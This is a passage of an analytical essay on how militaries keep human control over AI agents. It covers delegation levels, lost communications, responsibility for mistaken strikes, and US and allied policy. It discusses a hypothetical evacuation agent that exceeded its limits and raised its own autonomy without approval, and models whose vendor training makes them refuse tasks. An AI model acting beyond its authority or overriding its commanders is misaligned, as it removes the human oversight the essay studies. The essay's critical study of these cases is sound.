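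A commander can cut the load by changing which actions need permission. Suppose ten of each agent's 12 hourly requests concern minor changes of route, and the commander moves these from "ask" to "tell". The load from requests falls from 1.5 to 0.25. Skimming each of the 100 hourly reports for five seconds adds about 0.14, which still leaves the supervisor much more time for the serious requests.

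Unfortunately, this also removes the routine decisions that kept the supervisor familiar with what the agents were doing. When an agent asks to attack a truck, the supervisor may have to work out where it is and what has happened over the past hour, so the 45 seconds could become several minutes. Commanders should therefore measure how long supervisors take over serious requests after a quiet period, instead of assuming that less work always means better supervision.

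### The evacuation vehicle loses contact

More time and attention do not help if the link fails, as happens at the end of the evacuation story. The detour around the fallen tree would add 7% to the journey, which is above the commander's 5% limit, so the agent sends a message. The message does not get through, and the agent sends a second one saying that it is in a communications dead zone and will proceed at once to save time.

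When the commander receives the notification and approves the detour, the vehicle is already partway through it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should. They say the vehicle exceeded its original limits to serve the wider intent of saving the soldier's life, staying concealed and avoiding delay.

But the order was unclear. If a departure from the route would add more than 5%, the agent was to "notify me with a recommendation". This could mean that the agent had to report what it was doing, in which case it complied as far as it could. It could also mean that the agent had to wait for an answer, since there is little point in recommending something that has already begun. Hepworth and colleagues lean towards the second reading, describing the agent as seeking guidance and the detour as originally unapproved. A back-brief that covered lost contact would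 have revealed the ambiguity before the vehicle left.

If the order required permission, whether the agent was right to go ahead depends on which of three rules applies.

Under a rule to **stop when unauthorised**, the vehicle should have waited by the tree. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, makes inaction the default before high-stakes actions, which is usually sensible when the action is irreversible. But here waiting could kill the passenger. The vehicle could have driven back to where it last had contact, but even a two-minute return would have added more than 3% to an hour-long journey. A rule to stop therefore has to specify where the agent should go and how long it should wait.

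The agent could **follow a pre-set contingency**. The commander could have added, "If you cannot reach me within one minute, you may take a detour of up to 10%." The agent would then have gone ahead with permission. Devitt's advance control directives could hold such rules for a whole type of mission. This works only if somebody foresees the problem, though losing contact is one of the easier ones to foresee in war.

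**Acting on intent** is disciplined initiative, which doctrine expects of a human subordinate who cannot reach the commander. The detour fits the commander's stated purpose, and a misjudgment is likely to do limited harm. But the commander may have learned something since the vehicle left, such as that an enemy patrol is on the alternative route. The commander's later approval shows only agreement with the result, not that the agent had authority when it turned off the track.

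A contingency limit is the best of these options for the evacuation, with intent as a guide for problems nobody foresaw. The limit should cover the total delay. Dust had already slowed the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the journey, and it is unclear whether the 7% includes this. If it does not, the journey is now 9–10% longer than planned, and a 10% limit would leave at most 1% for the next obstacle.

### The same lost message before a strike

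Suppose the agent flying the surveillance aircraft has orders to watch a road junction and, if it finds a rocket launcher, to "notify me with a recommendation". It sees what looks like a launcher beside a farmhouse and sends a message recommending a strike, but the link has failed. The agent may fire and send the details later if it interprets the order as a duty to report, but it will hold fire if it interprets the order as a duty to wait.

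The commander in the evacuation story could still have recalled the vehicle halfway through its detour. But a missile may hit before the message arrives, so later approval would change nothing for the people in the farmhouse. The table compares the rules in the two cases.

| Rule | Detour | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when unauthorised | The vehicle waits, and the casualty may die | The aircraft holds fire, and the launcher may escape and attack later |
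| Follow a pre-set contingency | The vehicle goes ahead within a second, wider limit | The aircraft fires only if the target and place meet conditions that a human approved |
| Act on intent | The vehicle takes the detour and reports it | The agent decides for itself whether the commander would want these people attacked |

Acting on the commander's intent is hardest to defend for the strike. Even if the commander wants to destroy launchers in general, the agent cannot infer from that whether this launcher is real, who is in the farmhouse, or how much harm to them the commander would accept. A human soldier may face the same uncertainty, but commanders have more reason to trust a soldier's judgment of people than an agent's.

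Stopping is the safer default, though people can die if the launcher later fires at a town. A pre-set contingency might reduce that risk without leaving the choice to the agent. Whether such a contingency is acceptable depends heavily on the surroundings, and Work describes two American weapons that illustrate this.

CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy introduced in 1979, was anchored in deep water and listened for hostile submarines. It ignored surface ships and released a torpedo without further human involvement. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects around the mine and friendly submarines would know where the mines were.

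LOCAAS was a small flying weapon designed to hunt missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because the risk of a mistaken attack grew with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

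The launcher beside the farmhouse is much more like a LOCAAS target than a CAPTOR target, because people may enter the area after the commander writes the contingency and the agent cannot ask about them. The agent should hold fire unless it is defending people against an immediate attack under rules that a human has already approved. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which Work quotes, similarly required a weapon to end an engagement or seek further human input if it could not finish within the time its commander intended.

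Defence against an incoming missile needs a different default, because a human may have no time to answer. An Aegis crew chooses a pre-set contingency when it lets its doctrine statements trigger a launch. That makes sense for a clear attack on the ship, but is much less suitable when the system may be mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did.

### Who may change the level

Commanders also need to decide who can change an agent's level of control during a mission. In the F/A-18 shootdown, one person made the launchers ready without knowing, or remembering, what mode the batteries were in. It would be safer for one named person to have authority over all the settings that together determine whether a weapon can fire. A change would take effect only after that person and the people operating the weapon had confirmed it.

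For most tasks, more people should be able to reduce an agent's freedom than to increase it. Anyone who sees a supply truck driving towards a minefield should be able to stop it, because an unnecessary stop usually only wastes time. Increasing an agent's freedom should require the mission commander or a named deputy, who would also set a time for the increase to expire. Missile defence is again an exception. Removing a battery's freedom to fire can leave people undefended, so it requires as much care as granting that freedom.

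An agent should generally be free to lower its own level, for instance by asking for help when its sensors disagree. But this can overload the supervisor. Suppose ten agents each make two requests an hour, a load of 0.25. If enemy jamming degrades their navigation and they all resume asking about routes, the load returns to 1.5 when the supervisor is already busy. Commanders should calculate the load for that moment as well as for a normal hour, and have a second supervisor ready if necessary.

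The evacuation vehicle instead raised its own level, which Hepworth and colleagues call "a failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". Engineers normally use "failsafe" for a system that falls back to a safer state when something breaks. A vehicle with a dying passenger may have no such state, so more freedom could be the less dangerous choice. But if agents always gained freedom when they lost contact, an enemy could give them more by jamming their radios. An agent might also conclude too quickly that it had lost contact. The vehicle announced its decision almost as soon as the first message failed.

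A commander can get much of the benefit without letting the agent set its own level. The commander authorises a higher level in advance and specifies what triggers it, such as three failed messages over one minute, recorded by a radio the agent does not control. Planning for lost contact is practical: DARPA's CODE programme, which *GURU* also describes, tested cooperating aircraft under one mission commander with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable.

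Contingency plans will still not cover every problem. For movement and other actions that are easy to reverse, a commander could let the agent act on the commander's intent within a firm limit, then report when contact returns. For lethal force, an agent should never be able to raise its own level of autonomy. The keyed switch on Aegis shows how to enforce this, because the software cannot unlock launchers that a person has locked.

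## Who answers for what the agent does?

An agent may still attack the wrong people after a person has unlocked a launcher. Suppose the agent flying the surveillance aircraft mistakes a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, fires, and kills a family. The commander did not choose that truck, the engineers who built the agent did not order an attack, and no court can punish the agent. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap.

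### Is there a responsibility gap?

Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots*, rejecting each possible culprit in turn. A commander's orders influence an autonomous machine but do not determine what it does. Its designers lose their connection to the outcome once the machine decides for itself, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is immoral.

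Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. An agent reaches the battlefield only because people trained, tested, bought and approved it and gave it a mission, so a human decision is always behind its actions.

But a person is not to blame just for being in the chain of causes, which also includes the mechanic who fuelled the aircraft. Devitt sets out the usual conditions for blame: the person decided freely, had the knowledge and ability to decide, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. An engineer who knew the agent confused pipes with launch tubes, and kept quiet, meets all of them. A commander who had good reason to believe the agent could tell the two apart probably does not meet them all. Investigators can use the chain to decide where to look, but they may find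 that everyone took reasonable care.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) puts responsibility on the programmer, who controls how the weapon learns and can predict its general behaviour. This argument is more convincing for a weapon that one company trains for one purpose than for an agent built on a general-purpose model, whose developers may not know how an army is using it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A general who signed one would have a strong reason to insist on testing. But the signature would not make the general guilty of an error that nobody could foresee, so it better justifies making the general resign than sending them to prison.

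*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes how the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller answers the argument by pointing out that people also make mistakes for which nobody can be punished. The comparison works for the irrigation pipes, because a pilot who made the same mistake in good faith would probably not have committed a war crime either. It works less well if the agent recognised a civilian truck and fired anyway because a quirk in its training rewarded any explosion. A soldier who did that would be a criminal, but nobody is criminally responsible for the agent's act if nobody could have foreseen it. The gap that machines add is made up of acts like this one, which would be crimes if a person committed them.

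The gap also applies only to individual guilt. An army can remove a commander who has committed no crime, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the action.

### Command responsibility, element by element

Lawyers often try to fill the gap with command responsibility, which covers commanders who fail to act when their subordinates commit crimes. A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* traces command responsibility to the trials after the Second World War. It requires a superior–subordinate relationship, knowledge or reason to know of the crime, and failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. A commander who took all reasonable measures is not guilty, even if the crime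 happened.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that the elements of command responsibility can apply to software that selects and attacks targets in computer networks. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that they cannot apply to any weapon.

To establish a superior-subordinate relationship, courts look for effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. When the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016, it listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to issue orders, withdraw forces and discipline members. Appeal judges later overturned the conviction. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of the signs fit an autonomous weapon, since a commander can direct it, change its instructions or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders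 can do this with any weapon, and that promotion and discipline make sense only for people.

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too fast to supervise or works where nobody can reach it. Their example is Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while out of contact with its operators. The doctrine therefore applies least well when an agent has the most freedom, which is also when people most want to use it to assign responsibility.

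Courts have used two standards for a commander's knowledge of crimes. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers military commanders who "should have known". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether they "had reason to know", and its appeal judges in the Blaškić case held that this required information actually available to the commander, so negligence was not enough. A commander whose files contain a report that the agent confuses pipes with launch tubes may meet both standards. If nobody tested the agent on farm vehicles and the commander never asked, the commander might meet only the Rome Statute's standard.

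Under that stricter standard, Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept technical ignorance as an excuse. A reasonable commander would install an available upgrade that made the weapon better at recognising civilian targets, and would not use a weapon in conditions where its behaviour was unpredictable. But they do not expect a commander to foresee every way a learning system might respond to a new environment.

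The duty to prevent crimes fits an AI subordinate fairly well, because commanders can test the system, restrict where it operates, give it a list of protected sites and switch it off. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander who can no longer control a cyber weapon inside an enemy network may even have to warn the enemy about it.

A commander's duty to punish subordinates is hard to apply to an AI agent. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the Rome Statute's broader word "repress", which could include repairing or withdrawing an agent. Spadaro doubts that reprogramming a weapon serves any purpose of punishment. She adds that if commanders can never punish a machine or hand it to a prosecutor, they lack the effective control that the first element of command responsibility requires.

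### A crime without a criminal

Command responsibility also requires that someone else committed a crime. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge as well as a harmful act, and in law a machine has neither intent nor knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias think the harmful act is enough to make the commander liable. They compare the machine to a soldier who has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, but whose commander may still be liable for failing to prevent the act. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions for particular people, whereas no machine can ever form the intent.

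Treating the agent's human operator as the subordinate does not always make the commander liable. If the operator launched the agent in good faith and it unexpectedly killed the family, the operator has probably committed no war crime. Because the commander's liability depends on the operator's crime, the commander is probably not liable either. Spadaro notes that this changes after the first malfunction, because both are then on notice of the fault. If the operator knowingly uses the faulty agent again and commits a crime with it, a commander who let that happen may be liable.

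Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to train and monitor the systems, but only people would be disciplined. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders. Even Buchan and Tsagourias, who are willing to call a weapon a subordinate, reject such a broad definition of a commander, because manufacturers and the officials who authorise a weapon do not control it in operation.

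Scharf and Bazzy developed their proposal for Lavender and Gospel, systems that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. People approved those attacks, so a court could begin with what those people knew and decided, without treating the software as a subordinate. The proposal also relies on a negligence standard, which Scharf and Bazzy base on customary law. But the ICRC words the customary rule as "had reason to know", the phrase that the Blaškić judges refused to read as negligence.

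### Miller's test for human control

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine differently in *Command Responsibility*. He defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. The weapon's design must let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

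He illustrates this with an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a human would. On a road far from any town, limits on where and when it operates may be enough, especially if roadblocks keep civilians away. Closer to a town, the commander may also need to mark places where the weapon must not fire. In the streets, where it cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles, a human may have to supervise it. The commander must then decide in advance whether it should stop attacking if the enemy jams the link to that person. The commander could also keep the weapon on the roads and send helicopters to the towns, because pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians.

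Miller accepts that nobody may be criminally liable for an unforeseeable failure, and compares such a failure to a guided bomb going astray. The commander must report it, and the army must investigate. If commanders keep using the weapon in the same way and the failure recurs, they will struggle to call it unforeseeable. If investigators cannot find the cause, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

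He says a failure can be unforeseeable only once, which is too optimistic for an AI agent. An agent that mistakes pipes for launch tubes may later mistake a crane for a radar mast, and an update may then introduce another fault. Each of these could count as a first failure. An army would have to decide how similar two failures must be before the first counts as a warning of the second. If only nearly identical failures count, commanders can repeatedly claim that they could not have foreseen what the agent did.

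Spadaro's objection defeats Miller's proposal as a way of convicting commanders for a machine's crimes, but it weakens his test for human control much less. She also considers command responsibility a useful guide to a superior's duties, including training operators to understand a weapon and ordering limits on its use. An army can require these duties without calling the weapon a subordinate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that states in the UN weapons talks have agreed to keep autonomous weapons within a human chain of command whose members are responsible for them.

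### One mistaken strike at four levels

Who should answer for the strike on the farm truck depends on how much of the decision each person kept. The table gives four versions of the strike.

| Who held the key decision | What went wrong | Who answers first | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who had to approve | The operator approved after a glance, though the picture showed the pipes | The operator | The software had cropped the pipes out of the picture |
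| A supervisor who could stop the strike | The agent gave 30 seconds' warning and the supervisor did nothing | The supervisor | The supervisor had twenty agents to watch |
| A commander who set the limits | The commander let the agent attack launchers across a valley full of farms at harvest time | The commander | A certificate wrongly stated that the agent could recognise farm vehicles |
| An official who certified the agent | The official approved it after tests that included no farm vehicles | The official | The developer had concealed earlier failures |

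As the agent gains freedom, the decisive human error happens earlier and affects more cases. The official misjudged how the agent would treat every similar truck, not just the one truck the operator misjudged. The official may have acted two years before the strike, which makes it easier to deny knowing what would happen.

Several people can be responsible for the same strike. A supervisor who was chatting to a friend is at fault, and so is the commander who assigned that supervisor more agents than anyone could watch. The supervisor's carelessness does not reduce the commander's responsibility. Before each mission, an army should name who answers for each decision and check that this person has the time, information and authority to make it. Otherwise it may blame an operator who had no real chance to prevent the strike.

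None of the errors in the table is necessarily a crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof finds that nobody is directly liable for a violation that no one intended or recklessly caused. Most cases would therefore end in retraining, dismissal or compensation.

### When agents give orders to other agents

Suppose the commander tells a planning agent to keep rocket launchers out of the valley. The planning agent asks a search agent to report any vehicle that could carry a launcher, and the search agent reports a farm truck beside a farmhouse. The planning agent then orders a third agent to attack "the launcher beside the farmhouse". The planning agent has treated a vehicle that could carry a launcher as a launcher, and no human wrote the order to attack it.

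Human staffs also garble messages, but each officer who passes on an order answers for its wording. Spadaro cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that a commander can hand authority only to another responsible human and must then oversee that person. A chain of agents has no such person in the middle. Nichols holds the commander who fielded the agents fully responsible. The army then knows whom to question, but the commander may not even know how many orders the agents have issued. If each agent that receives an order sends one to each of five other agents, then within three rounds a single human order produces 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 orders that no human wrote.

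An army could forbid agents to pass on more authority than they hold, and require a human to write or approve every order to use lethal force. The limit on authority would not have saved the family if the planning agent was already authorized to order attacks on launchers. Human approval might have, but only if the human saw the search agent's original report. Each order should therefore include the evidence behind it, so that whoever checks it can see that "launcher" began as a guess.

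### Records for reconstructing a decision

Nichols wants units to keep model versions, mission orders, the tasks agents give each other and every human intervention. To reconstruct the strike on the truck, investigators would need somewhat more:

- the commander's order, the agent's back-brief and any later change to its limits
- every order between agents, with a link to the human order it came from
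- the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and the tools it could use
- the sensor data and messages the agent received, with times
- what each human saw, for how long, and how many other requests were waiting
- the test results and known faults, and who had received them

The agents should not be able to alter these records. An aircraft should also send copies of the most important records while its link works, because it may not come back.

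Scharf and Bazzy expect "black box" data to provide an objective account of an AI system's internal operations. Such data may show what the system computed but not why, and a language model's own explanation may be false. Investigators can rerun an agent's decision, which they cannot do with a soldier's. They could give the same version the same inputs 100 times, then remove the pipes from the picture and repeat the test.

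The results would help to show who was at fault. If the agent attacked the truck in 97 of the 100 runs, almost any test with a similar truck would have exposed the problem, and the official who certified the agent has much to explain. If it attacked in only three, 20 such tests would have had a less than even chance of exposing it.

The records of what people saw are the easiest to neglect. A computer logs the moment an operator presses "approve", but it may not log the cropped picture the operator saw or the queue of other requests. Investigators who have only the approval record will tend to blame the operator.

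## What military doctrine and policy say, and what they leave undecided

Investigators can judge an operator fairly only if a rule stated beforehand what the operator had to decide. The main American rule partly does this for weapons that choose their own targets, but it does not cover most of the other work that armed forces give to AI agents.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. Commanders can exercise their judgment beforehand, for example by studying a weapon's test results and choosing where and when to release it.

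Other provisions make the phrase more specific. Each weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Its console must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. This rule might have prevented a Patriot battery from shooting down an American F/A-18 in 2003. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

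The directive's strictest requirement depends on who selects the target. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* reproduces the directive's glossary, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Weapons that an operator can override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An order to attack one particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a specific group, but an order to attack any tank of a certain model does not, because it leaves the selection to the weapon.

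The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. This applies to any weapon with an autonomous mode, so an aircraft that can choose its own targets needs both reviews even if its commander always keeps that mode switched off. The directive exempts some uses, including the supervised defence of crewed ships against missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

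The table applies these rules to several of the systems discussed so far.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need the senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that evacuates a casualty | No, because it is unarmed | No |
| Software agent that plans a brigade's fuel deliveries | No, because it is not a weapon system | No |
| Software agent that attacks a computer network | No, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities | No |
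| Aircraft that can strike only a truck its operator has selected | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Aircraft that chooses which transmitters to jam | Yes, if the jammer counts as a weapon | No, if it affects only equipment and does no physical harm |
| Supervised system that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Aircraft that searches a valley and chooses which launchers to strike | Yes | Yes |

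Only the last system needs the senior reviews. That is reasonable if the main danger is a weapon that selects its own targets, but it leaves out the most numerous agents. Fudan University cites a Pentagon statement that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, within five months of its launch. Most of them probably do office work, but an agent that plans fuel deliveries badly can still strand a battalion.

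The exclusion of cyber capabilities is harder to defend, because an agent that shuts down a power grid can kill hospital patients. Other policies govern cyber operations, but this directive's requirement for human judgment does not apply to such an agent.

Policy also places few limits on AI that recommends targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and prioritise possible targets as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. An operator who accepts the computer's suggestion after a few seconds seems to satisfy that condition, although Sharkey would say the operator had not really deliberated.

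Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon and does not cover early scientific research, according to Breaking Defense. The directive also binds only the Pentagon and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Pentagon follows its rules, because officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the reviews.

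### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by early December, although it may have issued one quietly. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

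The memorandum requires the update to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose. "Individual" ordinarily means a human being, so under this definition an AI agent must respect the chain but has no place in it. The memorandum does not define "respect", so it is unclear whether an agent need only stay within its orders or must also check that the person giving them has the authority to do so.

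The memorandum also says AI must be controllable, meaning people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It sets no time limit for that action. An agent might meet this definition if an officer reads its log in the morning and fixes any faults, but the officer would be too late to stop anything the agent did overnight.

The memorandum does not require the update to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The defence secretary could therefore keep, strengthen or drop the directive's central requirement and still comply with the memorandum.

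Much of the public debate is about definitions. CSIS argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the meaning of "autonomous weapon system", which depends on what a system does, not its physical form. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A better definition would help officials decide which weapons need a review, but it would not settle how closely a commander should supervise an agent that passed.

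### Limits set by the company

An agent's bounds may also come from the company that built its model. In February 2026 the US government ended its contract with the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, a California court issued a preliminary injunction in March, and a federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay in April.

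NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

This clearly rules out a company switching off an agent in the middle of a mission. It is less clear whether it also rules out a model that the company trained to refuse certain requests before the government bought it. The company changes nothing after delivery, but the model's training still prevents some uses.

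It can be hard for a commander to know where an agent's limit came from. An agent that declines to plan an attack may be following the commander's delegation limit or its vendor's training. The commander can lift a delegation limit with an order but may need an engineer to remove a limit that came from training. A test before the mission should show which kind it is, because the agent's explanation of its refusal may be wrong.

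### A targeting doctrine that nobody outside can read

Doctrine may have changed faster than policy. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 on a new American targeting doctrine. The Pentagon reportedly approved the doctrine in April without disclosing it. According to the post, commanders no longer have to approve each engagement in advance. Instead, they supervise the AI's target recommendations, watch for civilians, and can veto a strike, though they may have only seconds to do so.

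The Pentagon has not released the text, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for such a large change. The summary also treats as one two arrangements that give a human very different amounts of control. A system that strikes only if a human accepts its recommendation is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, while one that strikes unless a human vetoes it is at level 6.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the service has rewritten its own targeting publication to include updates from JP 3-60, the joint doctrine on targeting, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm. This supports the claim that the joint doctrine changed, but not the claim that it lets weapons attack AI-selected targets unless a human vetoes the attack. If the doctrine does allow this, those weapons would still need the senior reviews required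 by the 2023 directive, except in exempt uses.

### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". A defence secretary could then no longer drop that requirement by revising a directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

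The draft would allow autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only decision it would categorically forbid AI to make is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would let AI help choose targets for nuclear weapons, a use that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

The requirement for supervision is ambiguous in the hardest case, when a weapon loses its communications link. A human may be able to supervise a launcher-hunting aircraft whenever its link works, but the link may then fail for an hour. If the law requires only that a human be able to supervise the weapon in normal conditions, the aircraft complies. If it requires that a human be able to supervise every attack, the aircraft has to hold fire until contact returns.

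A less prominent provision of the draft, which could matter more to commanders, would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If one unit reported that its agent had nearly attacked a truck full of irrigation pipes, other commanders with the same agent could no longer say that the mistake was unforeseeable. The draft also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

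The House text deals with agents that advise. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These guidelines would cover many of the agents that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Neither draft is binding until Congress passes a final bill.

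The Pentagon is reorganising its autonomous forces. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed systems. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American operations. Each service will set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

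Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the deadlines set in a one-page memo of 30 November: directions to the services on robotics careers by 4 December, talks with Congress by the end of the year, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. The new command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

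None of those deadlines concerns how much a human must decide. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems on a large scale while "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less than the enemy. The Senate committee also wants a robotics command responsible for doctrine and joint training. That command could set common levels of control for all the services.

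### What allies and the UN talks say

American allies use similar words without agreeing on what they require. The table sets out the phrases, mostly as The Cove quotes them.

| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| US, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| UK, JSP 936 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| UK, *Ambitious, safe, responsible* | Meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
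| NATO, principles for responsible use of AI (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australia, defence AI policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

Judgment, oversight and control are different things. An officer who carefully decides to launch a weapon has used judgment, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. Oversight suggests that someone keeps watching. Control requires a way to change what the weapon does. Because the UN phrase includes both judgment and control, it is potentially the most demanding in the table. But "context-appropriate" doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. A government could argue that very little human control is appropriate in a fast missile attack,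 and many critics of autonomous weapons would agree.

The Cove calls the American, British and NATO phrases siblings because all three are based on the same law of war. They differ in the procedures, training and records that each implies. Forty-two states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN talks in September 2025. Australia did not join them and has instead co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so the UN wording is not yet binding on any state.

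Australia's policy commits it to a legal review of new weapons, but The Cove finds no published standard for how a commander should handle a target recommendation from AI. Australian commanders in a coalition therefore follow whatever standard their partner built into the AI tool.

### Does an agent have a rank?

Hepworth and colleagues propose giving robots the equivalent of a rank. None of these doctrine and policy texts does so, and NSPM-11's definition of the chain of command weighs against the idea. Even the memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command treats robotics as a career for people.

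An agent doesn't need its own rank, but it needs information about everyone else's. If a lieutenant dies, the platoon sergeant takes command and the soldiers know whom to obey. An agent that accepts orders only from the lieutenant's account will reject the sergeant's orders. If it accepts orders from anyone in the platoon, an enemy with a captured radio may be able to redirect it.

The staff could load the order of succession before the mission and let the next person take over with a code. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, since units change their people more often than their equipment. Exercises should include the sudden loss of a commander, to test whether the agent responds to the successor.

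### Who may order a level of control?

Directive 3000.09 partly settles who may change the level of human control over a weapon. Combatant commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and must obtain the senior reviews before putting it to any use that requires them. The approval therefore limits how much autonomy they may allow. The directive does not specify what rank may change the level of control within that limit, such as from having the weapon ask permission to letting it attack under supervision.

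The rule needs to cover anyone who can change the setting, as well as anyone who may order the change. One could argue that the directive doesn't need to say who may order it, because every unit already has a commander who can. Relying on the commander works for a missile battery, whose crew receives weapons control orders through a familiar system. It works less well for software, because a technician who edits the fuel agent's permissions can change "ask" to "free" as effectively as a colonel can, perhaps while fixing something else.

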